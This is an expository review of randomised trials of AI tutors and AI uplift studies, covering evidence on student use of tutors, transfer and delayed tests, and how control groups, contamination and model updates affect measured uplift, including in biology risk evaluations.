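Of the three trials, the one in Tennessee best shows what students do with a tutor that doesn't give them the answer. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, randomly chose grades within 18 middle schools to use Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises, during daily remedial mathematics sessions. Its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which responds with hints and questions, was one click away on every exercise.

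Nearly all the students tried Khanmigo at least once, but few made a habit of it. Message records from the second year show that the median student contacted the tutor in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Oreopoulos and Low also sorted the messages by type:

| What students sent | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A bare answer to one of Khanmigo's questions | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
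| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| "idk", a request for the answer, or similar | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

The bare answers may show a student making as little effort as possible, but a short answer is also a natural reply to a tutor that keeps asking short questions.

Oreopoulos and Low conclude that most of the gain came from the practice. Students gained about as much per hour as other research has found for Khan Academy without AI. Among students with the program, those who mastered more skills each week improved more, while the number of chats made no difference once the researchers accounted for mastered skills. That last comparison is not randomised, but it is consistent with the low level of use.

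In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned 30 instructors at Maryland, with 2,379 students between them, to teach with or without the AI tutor. Students sought information, explanations or solutions in about 74% of requests. About 11% of requests concerned practice or test preparation, and in only 0.7% did students ask for feedback on their own work.

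The assistant had a tutor mode, which guided students towards an answer, and a default direct mode, which gave them the answer. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, the education professor Bartanen (2026) quotes a statement from the study that only two instructors were using tutor mode at the end of the term. Despite its title, the trial therefore mainly tested the effect of offering students an ordinary chatbot loaded with course materials.

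### Why the three results differ

The most obvious difference between Sierra Leone and Tennessee is how much time students spent. Students in Sierra Leone used Gemini for about 15 hours in two months. In Tennessee, even in the better second year, students averaged 10.8 hours on the whole platform, and for most of that time they were practicing without messaging the tutor. The total effect was four times as large in Sierra Leone, but the estimated gain per hour was only a little over twice as large (0.016 standard deviations, compared with 0.007 in Tennessee). The hours don't measure quite the same thing, but the difference in time spent probably explains a good part of the gap.

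The rest may have little to do with the AI. In Tennessee, 14 of the 18 schools used some mathematics software in their control sessions, so Khanmigo was being compared with other programs that adapt to the student. In Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce, the alternative was an ordinary lesson. The tests also differed. Kulik and Fletcher found much larger effects on tests written to fit a course than on standardised ones. Only the Sierra Leone trial used a test written to fit the course, although half its questions covered material from outside the trial period.

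A scheduled lesson also got students to use the tutor, which a change to the software alone did not. In January 2026 Khan Academy made Khanmigo open by default on the exercise page, and Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote to it. Oreopoulos told the education news outlet Chalkbeat that Khanmigo was ready for a keen student who wanted a good tutor, but that most students did not use it that way. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment. The most encouraging results on a delayed test came when AI help was part of a routine that kept students practising until they had mastered an exercise, though even those gains were only marginally significant.

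The negative result from Maryland is much harder to explain, and it is weak evidence that AI tutors harm learning. Only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant. If it had no effect on the rest, an average loss of 0.29 standard deviations would require a loss of about 1.9 standard deviations among users, nearly as large as Bloom's two-sigma effect but in the opposite direction. Recorded participation in online course activities fell by about 0.9 standard deviations, which by the same arithmetic implies a fall of six among users. That isn't believable, especially since about 40% of users had only one session. Bartanen reasonably argues that if the effects are real, most of them must have come from something other than students using the assistant.

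Chance differences between instructors may explain the result, since each arm had only 15 instructors and each instructor brought a whole class of students. Instructors may also have changed their courses because they knew that students had an assistant. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tool displaced other learning activities, and users did report asking their instructors fewer questions. Displacement could explain a small loss, but hardly one this large. The university has not settled the matter either, and Palmer (2026) reports in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* that it is still holding off on a wider release.

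AI can also help university students. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covered 7,200 students over three semesters, with instructors designing AI tools for their own classes. Students' results improved on supervised, in-person exams. In Maryland, by contrast, instructors received a ready-made assistant and mostly left it in its default mode. Across these trials, AI helped more when a teacher had planned what students would do with it, though no single trial directly compared that with leaving students to themselves.

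### What this means for uplift studies

At least one trial, by Bastani and colleagues, has randomly assigned people to a chatbot that gives answers or one that gives hints. Its practice scores measure the uplift from each. But the trial concerned school mathematics, and the hint version also had better material.

In biology, neither Zhang and colleagues nor the researchers in the eight-week laboratory trial randomly assigned some participants to a chatbot that sets out a whole procedure and others to one that gives a step at a time. The tutoring results therefore apply to such studies only by analogy. They give a reason to think that granularity could change the measured uplift, but they don't show by how much, or even in which direction.

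The analogy is weakest for physical tasks. A student can complete a mathematics exercise by copying the answer, but someone who is given the whole procedure for replacing a gear cable still has to replace the cable. Having all the instructions at the start could even help, for instance by showing which tools to fetch. A chatbot that gave only hints might only slow the repair down.

The tutoring research's findings on feedback carry over best. Andes could mark every step because students entered every step into it. A chatbot can respond to a loose bolt only if the user mentions it or sends a picture, and novices may not realise that anything is wrong. Even students who could see that they had made a mistake rarely turned to Khanmigo, and hardly anyone at Maryland asked the assistant to check their work. If novices at a workbench behave the same way, they will get plenty of instructions from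 a chatbot but very little feedback on what they have done.

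## Transfer tests and performance without the AI

In the trial by Bastani and colleagues, an ordinary chatbot raised students' scores during practice but lowered them in a later exam without AI. The exam was a transfer test, which people take after practising, either on a new task or on the same kind of task without the help. Transfer tests vary widely, and someone can pass one and fail another.

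### Four kinds of test

| Test | Example from the bicycle study | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same task without help | Replace the same gear cable again, without the chatbot | Can the person repeat what they did? |
| Similar new task | Replace a brake cable | Did they learn a method, or only one sequence of actions? |
| Distant new task | Free a stuck throttle cable on a lawnmower | Did they learn how cables and levers work in general? |
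| Delayed test | Any of these, a month later | How much have they kept? |

A way of practising that gives worse results during practice can give better results on a delayed test. *Transfer*, a review for biology teachers, describes an experiment in 54 middle-school mathematics classrooms, where some students got worksheets that mixed different types of problem and others got worksheets that grouped problems by type. Mixing usually makes people do worse while they practise. But in a surprise test a month after practice ended, the students with mixed worksheets scored 61% and the others 38%. Good performance during practice is therefore a poor sign of lasting learning, which matters here because a good chatbot makes practice much easier.

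Psychologists have argued for more than a century about how often people apply what they have learned to new situations. In 1901 Thorndike and Woodworth found that people who had practised estimating the areas of rectangles were little better at estimating the areas of circles and triangles. Some later researchers concluded that transfer is rare and depends on how similar the two situations are.

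Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, blame the long dispute on researchers' failure to specify what kind of transfer they were testing. They describe nine dimensions on which tests can differ. Three concern what the person has learned: whether it is a fixed routine or a general principle, whether the test looks for speed, accuracy or a better approach, and whether the person has to remember the skill unprompted. The other six describe the change of setting:

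| Dimension | A small change | A large change |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge domain | Another bicycle | A lawnmower |
| Physical context | The same workshop | A roadside |
| Time | The same afternoon | Next year |
| Purpose | Another test | A ride to work that depends on the repair |
| Social context | Alone both times | Alone, then in a team |
| Modality | Hands-on both times | Hands-on, then a written quiz |

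A test can be near to the training on one dimension and far from it on another, so "far transfer" has no single meaning. Barnett and Ceci conclude that estimating a single effect size for it makes no sense. They find substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions, but researchers have never tested other important conditions.

According to *Transfer*, transfer requires a person to recognise that earlier knowledge is relevant, recall it correctly, and then apply it. A chatbot can do the first two steps for its user. If someone types "my brakes feel loose", the chatbot can point out that last week's work on the gear cable is relevant. A person can therefore perform well with the chatbot even if they are completely unable to recognise when a method applies.

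### Preparation for future learning

Most transfer tests require people to solve a problem alone, without looking anything up, asking a colleague, or trying something and revising it. In *Rethinking Transfer*, Bransford and Schwartz (1999) call this "sequestered problem solving", after the practice of isolating a jury from outside information. They accept that these tests are useful for studying full expertise, but argue that the tests are too blunt to detect the smaller changes that lead up to it. They propose testing preparation for future learning instead, meaning how well earlier experience helps someone learn the next thing when books, people and feedback are available.

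In one study, ten-year-olds and college students wrote plans to save bald eagles from extinction. Both groups' plans were badly inadequate, so a conventional test would have shown almost no benefit from years of extra schooling. The researchers then asked both groups what they would want to find out. The children asked how big eagles are and what they eat, while the college students asked which ecosystems support eagles and which specialists a recovery plan would need. The college students still couldn't solve the problem, but they were much better prepared to learn how.

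Bransford and Schwartz also describe research on people who learned one text editor and then switched to another. Their earlier experience helped much more on the second day than on the first, so a single short test would have missed most of the benefit.

A sequestered test measures only what a person can do with no help at all. This is harsher than ordinary life, where someone who loses access to a chatbot usually still has the web, manuals and other people. A person who fails the test may also have learned enough to pick up the procedure quickly from a manual.

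### Consultants attempting data science

*GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports one of the clearest cases of a large gain with AI and no detectable gain afterwards. They randomly assigned 986 consultants at the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG) to an AI arm or a control arm. Of these, 573 started the experiment, and the main analysis covers the 487 who submitted work for both of their tasks. Dropout did not differ significantly between the arms.

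The AI group had access to ChatGPT running GPT-4 and received 15 to 20 minutes of training in using it for technical problems. The control group received equally long training in using Google and sites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. This made the control group a more demanding comparison than people searching the web without guidance.

Each consultant then attempted two of three 90-minute data science tasks, which the designers had chosen because GPT-4 could help with them but could not complete them alone. The researchers compared the consultants' results with the average for BCG data scientists who did the tasks without AI.

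| Task | Control arm, points below data scientists | AI arm, points below data scientists | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 63 | 14 | 49 |
| Statistics | 32 | 12 | 20 |
| Prediction | 43 | 26 | 17 |

Wiles and colleagues had planned to count fully correct answers to the coding task, but only five consultants with ChatGPT and none in the control arm produced one in the time allowed. They switched to a weighted score for how many of ten steps each person got right. The 49 points therefore measure progress through the task rather than correct completion.

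Afterwards, both arms answered five technical questions and were told not to use ChatGPT. The AI arm did no better overall. Its scores on individual questions ranged from about 8 percentage points below the control arm's to 5 points above, and none of the differences was statistically significant at the 5% level.

Wiles and colleagues compare the AI to an exoskeleton, a wearable frame that makes people stronger only while they have it on, and conclude that the consultants retained little or no knowledge. The test doesn't support a conclusion that strong. It had only five questions, and one, about the chance of three heads in three coin tosses, was so easy that 91% of the control arm got it right. The controls had also spent the session practising, so equal scores could mean that both arms learned something. In a later version of the paper, *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge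 Workers*, they more cautiously report no evidence that the AI arm was better at answering questions without ChatGPT.

The test also changed what Barnett and Ceci call the modality, since consultants who had been writing and running code now had to answer quiz questions about it. They didn't repeat the coding task without ChatGPT, so the trial can't show how much of the 49-point gain would have survived. It also can't show whether they would have learned Python faster the following week, which is what Bransford and Schwartz would want to know.

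Hours of using ChatGPT did have one measurable after-effect, which was overconfidence in what it could do. After the tasks, consultants estimated how likely GPT-4 was to answer seven questions correctly. Four were beyond its abilities, including one about the best next move in a game of noughts and crosses. On those four, the AI arm's estimates were 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the control arm's, although the two arms had been about equally confident before the experiment. This overconfidence may not have hurt their work much, since consultants who were overconfident at the start gained only slightly less from ChatGPT than the others.

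The experiment took place in March and April 2024 with GPT-4, which is now an old model. The designers built the tasks around its weaknesses, so the sizes of the gains are a poor guide to how much current models would help. The gap between assisted and unassisted results depends less on the particular model, because a more capable AI can leave its user with even less to work out.

### What happens after a week or two

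The consultants took their quiz in the same experiment as the tasks. *Efficacy of a Computer Tutor that Models Expert Human Tutors* (Olney, D'Mello and colleagues, 2025) reports a study that also included a delayed test. In 2011, 34 students at an American high school had sessions of about 35 minutes with Guru, a biology tutor that talks with students in typed dialogue, and similar sessions with human tutors who knew biology. Each session covered a topic from the previous week's class. Students studied other topics only in class. They took tests before and right after each session, and again one to two weeks later.

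| Questions answered correctly | Before | Straight after | One to two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics tutored by Guru | 41% | 64% | 55% |
| Topics tutored by a person | 43% | 63% | 56% |
| Topics taught only in class | 44% | 49% | 40% |

Nearly all of Guru's lead lasted. Students scored 15 percentage points higher on topics they had covered with Guru than on topics they had only covered in class, both straight after the session and on the later test. The effect size of this lead fell only from 0.50 to 0.45. Measured from the first test, Guru's effect size fell further, from 0.71 to 0.36 within a fortnight, but students also forgot the topics they had only covered in class.

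Both pairs of figures are correct. The fall from 0.71 to 0.36 shows how much students forgot. The fall from 0.50 to 0.45 shows how much of the advantage over ordinary teaching disappeared, and it is the one that corresponds to uplift. A delayed test given only to the group that used the AI would make ordinary forgetting look like a failure of the AI.

Part of Guru's lead probably came from extra time, since students had a tutoring session on top of class for the tutored topics. All the students also had the same biology teacher, and a tutor might have added less if that teacher had been better.

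### Simulated surgery

The closest evidence on manual skill, which quizzes on biology and data science don't test, comes from trials at McGill University in Montreal. Medical students there remove a virtual brain tumour with two instruments that give a sense of touch. They practise on a simple version five times, then attempt a more realistic operation once without feedback.

*Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction* (Fazlollahi, Bakhaidar and colleagues, 2022) compared an AI tutor with a human expert who watched remotely, and with no feedback, in a trial with 70 students. Feedback came between operations. *Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills* (Yilmaz, Bakhaidar and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI that also gave spoken corrections during practice. That trial, with 97 students, compared the AI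 with an expert in the room and with feedback only after each operation.

In both trials, software scored performance from −1 (novice) to 1 (expert). Experts who did not know each student's group also rated videos of the realistic operation on a seven-point scale.

| Lead of the AI group over the expert-taught group | 2022 trial | 2024 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Last practice operation, software score | 0.76 | 0.33 |
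| Realistic operation, software score | 0.53 | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Realistic operation, human rating | 0.23 (not significant) | 0.19 (not significant) |

In the 2024 trial, the AI group had a clear lead while the AI voice was correcting them, but the lead almost disappeared once it stopped. Yilmaz and colleagues conclude that the AI produced better learning than in-person teaching, but their evidence comes mostly from performance with the AI's help. They suggest that the realistic operation might have shown a difference with more students or repetitions, which is possible, but the claim about learning remains unproven.

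The AI group's lead lasted much better in the 2022 trial, where students had practised without live help. But Kulik and Fletcher's warning about tests that match the teaching applies to manual skills too. Four of the 16 measures behind the software score were things the AI tutor taught, and the human raters used categories that the human instructors taught. Fazlollahi and colleagues acknowledge that either assessment alone could favour one group. The overlap can't explain all of the improvement, because eight measures that the AI had not taught also improved. The human raters also scored the AI group above the students without feedback in some categories, such as respect for tissue and economy of movement, but their global ratings showed no significant difference between the AI group and either of the other two.

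Human raters in the 2024 trial scored the AI group higher than students who got feedback only after each operation (4.30 against 3.47), but the two raters' exact scores agreed hardly more often than chance would predict. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, combined four studies with 268 participants and found that AI tutoring raised expert ratings by only 0.20 points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.39). It rated the certainty of this evidence as low. By contrast, a randomised trial by Giglio and colleagues (2025) found that personalised teaching by an expert led to better performance and transfer than the AI tutor.

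An overall score can also hide losses. Fazlollahi, Yilmaz and colleagues (2023), in *AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies*, followed 46 medical students and found changes in 52 measures that the AI-based course was not designed to teach. Students became safer, for example by damaging less healthy tissue, but removed the tumour more slowly.

The realistic operation in the two earlier trials was a near transfer test on most of Barnett and Ceci's dimensions. Students used the same simulator on the same day, and only the difficulty changed much. The 2024 trial was a single 90-minute session with no follow-up, so it can't show whether students still had the skill a week later.

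Unlike a chatbot, these tutors could also monitor the student's movements. The 2024 system assessed them five times a second, so it could correct a mistake that the student hadn't noticed. Even so, the AI tutor's lead over a human teacher almost disappeared once the corrections stopped.

### Which uplift studies test people without the AI

Li and colleagues, Bastani and colleagues, and the trials in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* all tested people again after AI access ended. Wiles and colleagues did too, but their quiz was a much weaker test than repeating the task. Chang and colleagues' *ChatBench* did not include such a test.

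The main findings from biology concern how people perform with AI. Neither Zhang and colleagues' headline ratio nor the comparison of the two arms in the eight-week laboratory trial shows what the AI arm could do afterwards without the models. Ten participants in Zhang and colleagues' study alternated between working with and without AI, but their results don't show this either. They did different tasks each time, and anything they learned from the AI could have carried over into the tasks without it, which would make the measured uplift smaller.

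### Whether retained skill matters

The argument for ignoring retained skill is that if the AI stays available, a person's ability includes what they can do with it. BCG's research arm, the BCG Henderson Institute, takes this view of employment and advises leaders to treat AI as an exoskeleton that lets staff take on work such as data science. An employer who pays for ChatGPT to get an analysis done may not care whether the consultant could do it alone.

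The argument is at least as strong for misuse. A person who wants to cause harm may need a procedure to work only once, and gains nothing by learning to do it unaided. If novices could finish the procedure with a chatbot's help, it would not be reassuring to find that they forget everything once they lose access to it.

But a company can end access by closing an account, retiring a model or adding safeguards that block certain requests. How much this reduces the risk depends on what users have already learned. Cutting off access removes most of the risk if users lose their ability without the AI, but it comes too late if they have kept the skill, which they can also teach to other people. A transfer test is the only direct way to tell these cases apart. The test matters less for models that people can download, because a developer can't take back the copies.

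People's own knowledge may also matter while they still have the AI. The BCG Henderson Institute warns that staff may not know enough to check the tool's output or notice its mistakes. In Wiles and colleagues' trial, consultants who could already code came within 5 points of the data scientists on the coding task when they used ChatGPT, while the AI arm as a whole came within 14 points. Those consultants may have differed in other ways, and the people with the least coding experience still gained the most on coding and statistics. But if skill helps people use AI well, a tool that teaches them nothing also limits how well they can use it.

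Assisted performance is the right main outcome for a study of whether novices can complete a procedure with AI. Such a study needs a transfer test only if someone uses its result to claim that the AI taught people the procedure, or that they could no longer complete it if the AI were withdrawn.

The distinction is also less clear in long studies. In an eight-week laboratory study, what participants learn in the first week can affect their work in the last, whether or not they still have a chatbot. Some of the assisted performance at the end may therefore be retained skill, and only a test without the AI could measure how much.

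## The control group and what can contaminate it

Uplift is a difference between two groups, so it depends on what the control group can use as well as on the AI. Suppose 25% of the people in the bicycle study succeed with a chatbot. The same chatbot's uplift is 23 percentage points if 2% of the control group succeed with only the tools in front of them, 15 points if 10% succeed with the web, and minus 35 points if 60% succeed with a mechanic on the phone.

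Researchers often don't publish why they chose their control or what went wrong with it. The best source on both is the interview study by Paskov and colleagues, led by the American research institute RAND and also released as a working paper, *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*. They approached 53 people and held 16 interviews of 30 to 70 minutes each. Fifteen of the 16 studies discussed were randomised trials with an AI arm and a control arm. Three of the studies will probably never be published, for commercial or security reasons, so the interviews include experience that isn't available anywhere else.

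The findings are practitioners' opinions, so they don't show how often each problem occurs or how much it changes the results. Nearly all the interviewees worked in the United States. Two of the researchers, Hong and Roberts-Gaal, also worked on the eight-week laboratory trial, which was running during the interviews. The close match between the trial's precautions and the interviewees' advice is therefore unsurprising.

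### What the control arm can use

Published studies have used at least five kinds of control:

| What the control arm has | What the uplift then measures |
|---|---|
| No help | What the AI adds to people's own knowledge |
| The internet without AI | What the AI adds to websites, videos and search engines |
| An older AI model | What a new model adds to one that people could already use |
| A human expert | How the AI compares with a teacher or adviser |
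| Equal training in another tool | What the AI adds beyond some coaching and a good alternative |

*ChatBench* had some people answer exam questions without help. This kind of control is simple, but few people have to work that way outside an exam.

Biology studies usually let the control group use the internet. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* did this with 100 participants, half of them biologists with PhDs. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator: Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial by Anthropic in which the control group had only basic internet resources, while the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed.

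"The internet" can still mean different things. In the laboratory trial, both arms could read forums such as Reddit but not post on them, and the researchers blocked email and messaging. Without these limits, a participant might have found an expert to help, and the trial would no longer have compared AI with websites. But novices outside the trial can ask strangers for help, and a chatbot is a good substitute for asking them. The limits therefore probably make AI look somewhat more useful than it would be to someone with full internet access.

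Materials that both arms receive can also change the uplift. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone attempting one long virology task the published paper behind it. Participants with AI scored 0.53 and controls 0.58, which was not a reliable difference, although the AI arm did better on the other seven sets of tasks. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the AI would have been most useful for finding the right source, which both arms already had. This may not be the whole explanation, because part of the instructions was accidentally left out and some models refused to help. But their explanation fits the physics experiments described earlier, in which a better text removed the advantage of having a tutor.

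An older model is a sensible control for a developer that wants to know what a new release would add. *Section 2: RSP Evaluations* is an online summary of Anthropic's system card (a report on a model's capabilities and safety tests) for Claude Mythos Preview. It describes a trial that compared people using the new model on a virology task with people using the older Claude Opus 4.6, and with a control group.

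Using only an older model as the control can hide a large change. Suppose 10% of people can repair the bicycle with the web alone, and three successive models raise that to 25%, 40% and 55%. Each step adds only 15 percentage points, but the success rate with the third model is 45 points higher than with the web alone. One of the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem.

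The surgery trials at McGill used human experts as a control. An AI that ties with an expert may still be useful, because both may be far better than a website. Experts are a particularly relevant comparison for misuse, since much of the worry is that AI could replace the expert help a novice lacks.

In the trial with BCG consultants, the control arm also received training. Otherwise, some of the AI arm's lead might have come from its 15 minutes of coaching on how to approach a technical problem.

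Paskov and colleagues found no agreed way to choose among these controls. One interviewee pointed out that programmers already had autocomplete before they had AI coding assistants, so "without AI" can mean several things. The interviewees wanted researchers to state which existing tool or way of working the AI would replace. They also suggested standard sets of control resources for common settings, which would make studies easier to compare.

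### A web without AI

An internet-only control was more realistic when people searched the web without AI. Google can now show an "AI Overview" with its search results, so someone who has never opened a chatbot may still get help from a language model. Zhang and colleagues told control participants to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the overview. The laboratory trial used firewalls to block AI summaries in search engines.

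These measures leave the control group with a version of the internet that many participants no longer use at home. They also can't remove AI-written text from ordinary web pages or undo what participants have already learned from chatbots. An internet-only control group can still show roughly what AI adds to a world without it, but it is less useful for estimating what one more model would add to the AI tools people already have.

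Some decisions do call for a comparison with a world without AI. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk if it meaningfully helps novices create a known threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Fixing the date prevents a model from looking safe merely because the previous one was nearly as capable. The framework's novices have a basic relevant technical background, so some are more experienced than the philosophy graduates in Zhang and colleagues' study.

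Paskov and colleagues distinguish a control, which is a group within a study, from a baseline, which is a reference point for comparing results between studies or over time. The 2021 tools that OpenAI compares against are a baseline. Because a study cannot recruit people from 2021, an internet-only control group today can only approximate that baseline.

People willing to work without AI may also become harder to find. In August 2025 METR (2026) began a second trial with experienced open-source programmers. The programmers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. More programmers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

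METR concluded that the trial was missing many of the people and tasks that AI helps most, so its estimates probably understate the benefit. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged people from taking part. The problem may be smaller with novices, who aren't used to doing the task with AI. But people who rely on chatbots for everything else might still refuse to join a study that could take away their chatbots for weeks. The laboratory trial had to exclude anyone who would not accept random assignment.

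### AI use in the control arm

Participants in the control group may use AI themselves, which Paskov and colleagues call "contamination," or be affected by other people's use of it, which they call "spillover." *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* illustrates spillover with an employee who shares AI-written templates with colleagues in the control group.

Both usually make uplift look smaller. Suppose 10 of the 100 control participants in the bicycle study secretly use a chatbot and do as well with it as the AI arm. The control arm's expected success rate rises from 10% to 11.5%, and the measured uplift falls from 15 points to 13.5. If half the control participants cheat, it falls to 7.5. Only widespread cheating can therefore hide a large effect.

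One interviewee expected more cheating than in a drug trial, where people in the control group probably can't get the drug. Interviewees suggested separating the two groups, blocking AI on the network, lending participants restricted laptops, and monitoring the control group. They also suggested letting people admit after the study, without penalty, that they had used AI.

Paying participants for success gives them a realistic motive to do the task well, but it also gives the control arm a motive to cheat. Most participants in Zhang and colleagues' written tasks worked on site for an hourly wage with no performance bonus. The study's platform recorded every request to a model but couldn't detect the use of other chatbots, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out.

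*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which reports the eight-week laboratory trial, describes much stricter controls. Participants used laptops and phones supplied by the researchers, who blocked AI tools on the devices and the network. This made it hard for the control arm to use AI in the laboratory, deliberately or through a search engine. But participants were there for only four hours a day, five days a week. Outside those hours, the researchers had to rely on participants' honesty in following the rules, which banned everyone from studying the tasks at home and banned the control arm from using AI.

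The two arms also worked in separate rooms, which stopped control participants from overhearing advice or copying the AI arm's work. The block on messaging stopped them from getting help by message. Neither measure could stop participants from discussing the work after they left.

Participants in the control arm later answered a survey about whether they had used AI during the study:

| Answer | Control participants |
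|---|---|
| Never | 65 |
| Once | 2 |
| Occasionally, in up to a quarter of sessions | 2 |
| No data | 7 |

Excluding the four people who admitted using AI did not change any of the trial's conclusions. If all seven people without data had also used it, the total would be 11 out of 76, or 14%. The true number could be higher, since the survey relied on people admitting that they broke a rule. Hidden AI use could help explain why the trial found no significant difference in its main outcome, but it would have to be far more common than the survey suggests to mask a large effect.

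Software can check written work for AI use without relying on people's honesty. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) randomly assigned 1,920 reviewers for a machine-learning conference to a conservative or a permissive policy on AI use. The researchers then ran some of the reviews through Pangram, which classifies text as written by AI or by people. Such software would be of little use in a laboratory, where someone could get advice from a chatbot and leave no trace of it in the finished sample.

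### Skill with AI

The uplift from a chatbot also depends on how well people can use it. The interviewee from an AI company expected little uplift among people who had never used generative AI, but thought they might succeed after six months of learning to use it. If one arm happens to contain more skilled AI users, that could also distort the comparison. Interviewees suggested measuring AI skill during recruitment, balancing it between the arms, adjusting for it in the analysis, or giving everyone some training.

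All 153 participants in the laboratory trial took four hours of training before they were randomly assigned to an arm. The course covered writing prompts, using images and documents, and dealing with false answers. It did not favour any company's models or use examples from the study. Because participants did not yet know their arm, those who would not get AI had no reason to take the course less seriously. Both arms also received any general benefit from the extra coaching.

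The training gave everyone in the AI arm a minimum level of skill, but four hours can't turn beginners into experienced users. The trial therefore measured the effect of AI on people with brief training. It can't show how people with no training or months of practice would have done. The control arm also learned to use AI and then had to work without it, whereas the BCG trial trained each arm in the tools it would have.

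### Models that change during a study

Paskov and colleagues regard most of these problems as familiar but harder to solve with AI. They single out changes to the model as specific to AI. A drug normally stays the same throughout a trial, but a developer can update a chatbot without telling its users. One interviewee had planned a cybersecurity study around models that could run code and install software. The same model later refused more requests, and the researchers could no longer get the earlier version.

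If participants get different versions of the model at the same time, the comparison within the study can become unfair. If everyone in the AI arm gets an update together, the comparison between arms may still be fair, but the result no longer applies to a single version. Interviewees wanted developers to keep versions fixed for the length of a study and label them clearly. Researchers can't arrange this alone when the model runs on a company's servers.

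The laboratory trial deliberately added new models while it was running. The AI arm got GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, about two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, in the final week. Everyone in the arm got access at the same point, so the change did not favour some participants over others. It was also realistic, because people outside a study can switch to a better model when one comes out. But the result applies to the models available that summer, most of them older than GPT-5, and can't show what effect GPT-5 would have had if participants had used it from the start.

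Zhang and colleagues also added Claude Opus 4 halfway through their study. Only 11% of participants used it, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results. Both studies dealt only with known model changes, and a list of model names would not reveal an update that kept the old name.

### What participants expect

In a drug trial, the control group can take a dummy pill so that nobody knows who is getting the treatment. Zhang and colleagues point out that chatbot studies have no equivalent. Participants know whether they have AI, which can change how they behave.

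*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes two ways a control group can react to not having AI. Participants may make less effort because they are missing out (resentful demoralisation), which makes the uplift look larger. They may also work harder to prove they can manage without AI (compensatory rivalry), which makes it look smaller. Both could happen in the same study, and the average result would not show how much each contributed.

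The laboratory trial couldn't hide from participants which arm they were in, but it hid this from the people who scored and analysed the results. Participants submitted samples under a secret identification number. Two coordinators who had no part in the scoring collected the samples, mixed the two arms' samples together, and passed them on in batches. The researchers also wrote the analysis code before they learned who had been in which arm. These steps prevented scorers from favouring one arm and made it harder for analysts to choose a method because it gave the answer they wanted, but they didn't address how participants felt about the arm they were in.

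People in the control arm had some reason to be discouraged. Between the second and eighth weeks, they became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while people in the AI arm became less convinced that it was helping. But 64 people in each arm met the attendance requirement, and the two arms reported similar levels of effort and frustration. This is good evidence that the control arm didn't lose much motivation, though it can't rule out a small loss, or a few people working harder out of rivalry.

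Paskov and colleagues note that whether expectations are a source of error depends on the research question. Researchers who want to know what a model can contribute by itself should try to separate the effect of its advice from the effect of the confidence it gives people. But if they want to know what happens when novices get access to AI, both effects count, including when a novice keeps going because the chatbot is encouraging.

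### Time and attention in tutoring trials

In tutoring trials, the control group often gets less time or attention, a problem the laboratory trial largely avoided. Students who used Guru, the biology tutor, spent extra time on the topics it covered, and spending that time with a textbook might also have helped them.

In the laboratory trial, both arms had the same equipment and the same 39 four-hour sessions, and nobody taught either arm how to do the tasks. Extra time or staff attention therefore can't explain a difference between the arms. But the time limit affects what counts as uplift. If AI only helped people work faster, more of those using it would finish within eight weeks, and the trial would count people who could have finished in ten weeks as failures.

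Contamination is a bigger worry in tutoring research than it used to be, because a student whose class has no AI tutor can now open a chatbot at home. Few students in a control group could have obtained an experimental program such as Andes. Spillover between students, an older problem, was possible in the Sierra Leone trial, which assigned AI to some classrooms and not others in the same schools. Students could pass on what they had learned to friends in the control group. Randomly assigning whole schools would reduce that risk but would require many more schools for an equally precise result.

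## Written plans, test questions and the AI working alone

In most early uplift trials in biology, participants wrote a plan or answered questions instead of doing laboratory work, and experts scored the text. In 2024, when Los Alamos National Laboratory announced joint work with OpenAI on biological risk, it noted that earlier evaluations of GPT-4 had focused on written tasks.

The main reason was practical. Romero-Severson and colleagues point out that laboratory studies are difficult to run well and can take months, whereas OpenAI's first trial took each participant no more than five hours. OpenAI also considered access to information the most immediate risk, because the models of the time were best at bringing together existing written information.

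A written score doesn't measure the skill needed to carry out the plan. It also doesn't measure the help a chatbot might provide when something goes wrong during the work. Uplift measured from written plans may therefore be larger or smaller than uplift in the lab.

Chatbots write a lot, which can also distort scores for written text. OpenAI found that people with GPT-4 gave longer answers with more relevant details, but suspected that some of them had only written more down. Someone using a search engine may find a detail and not record it. If scorers give points for detail, the AI arm can score higher even when both arms know the same things.

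### Two trials from 2024

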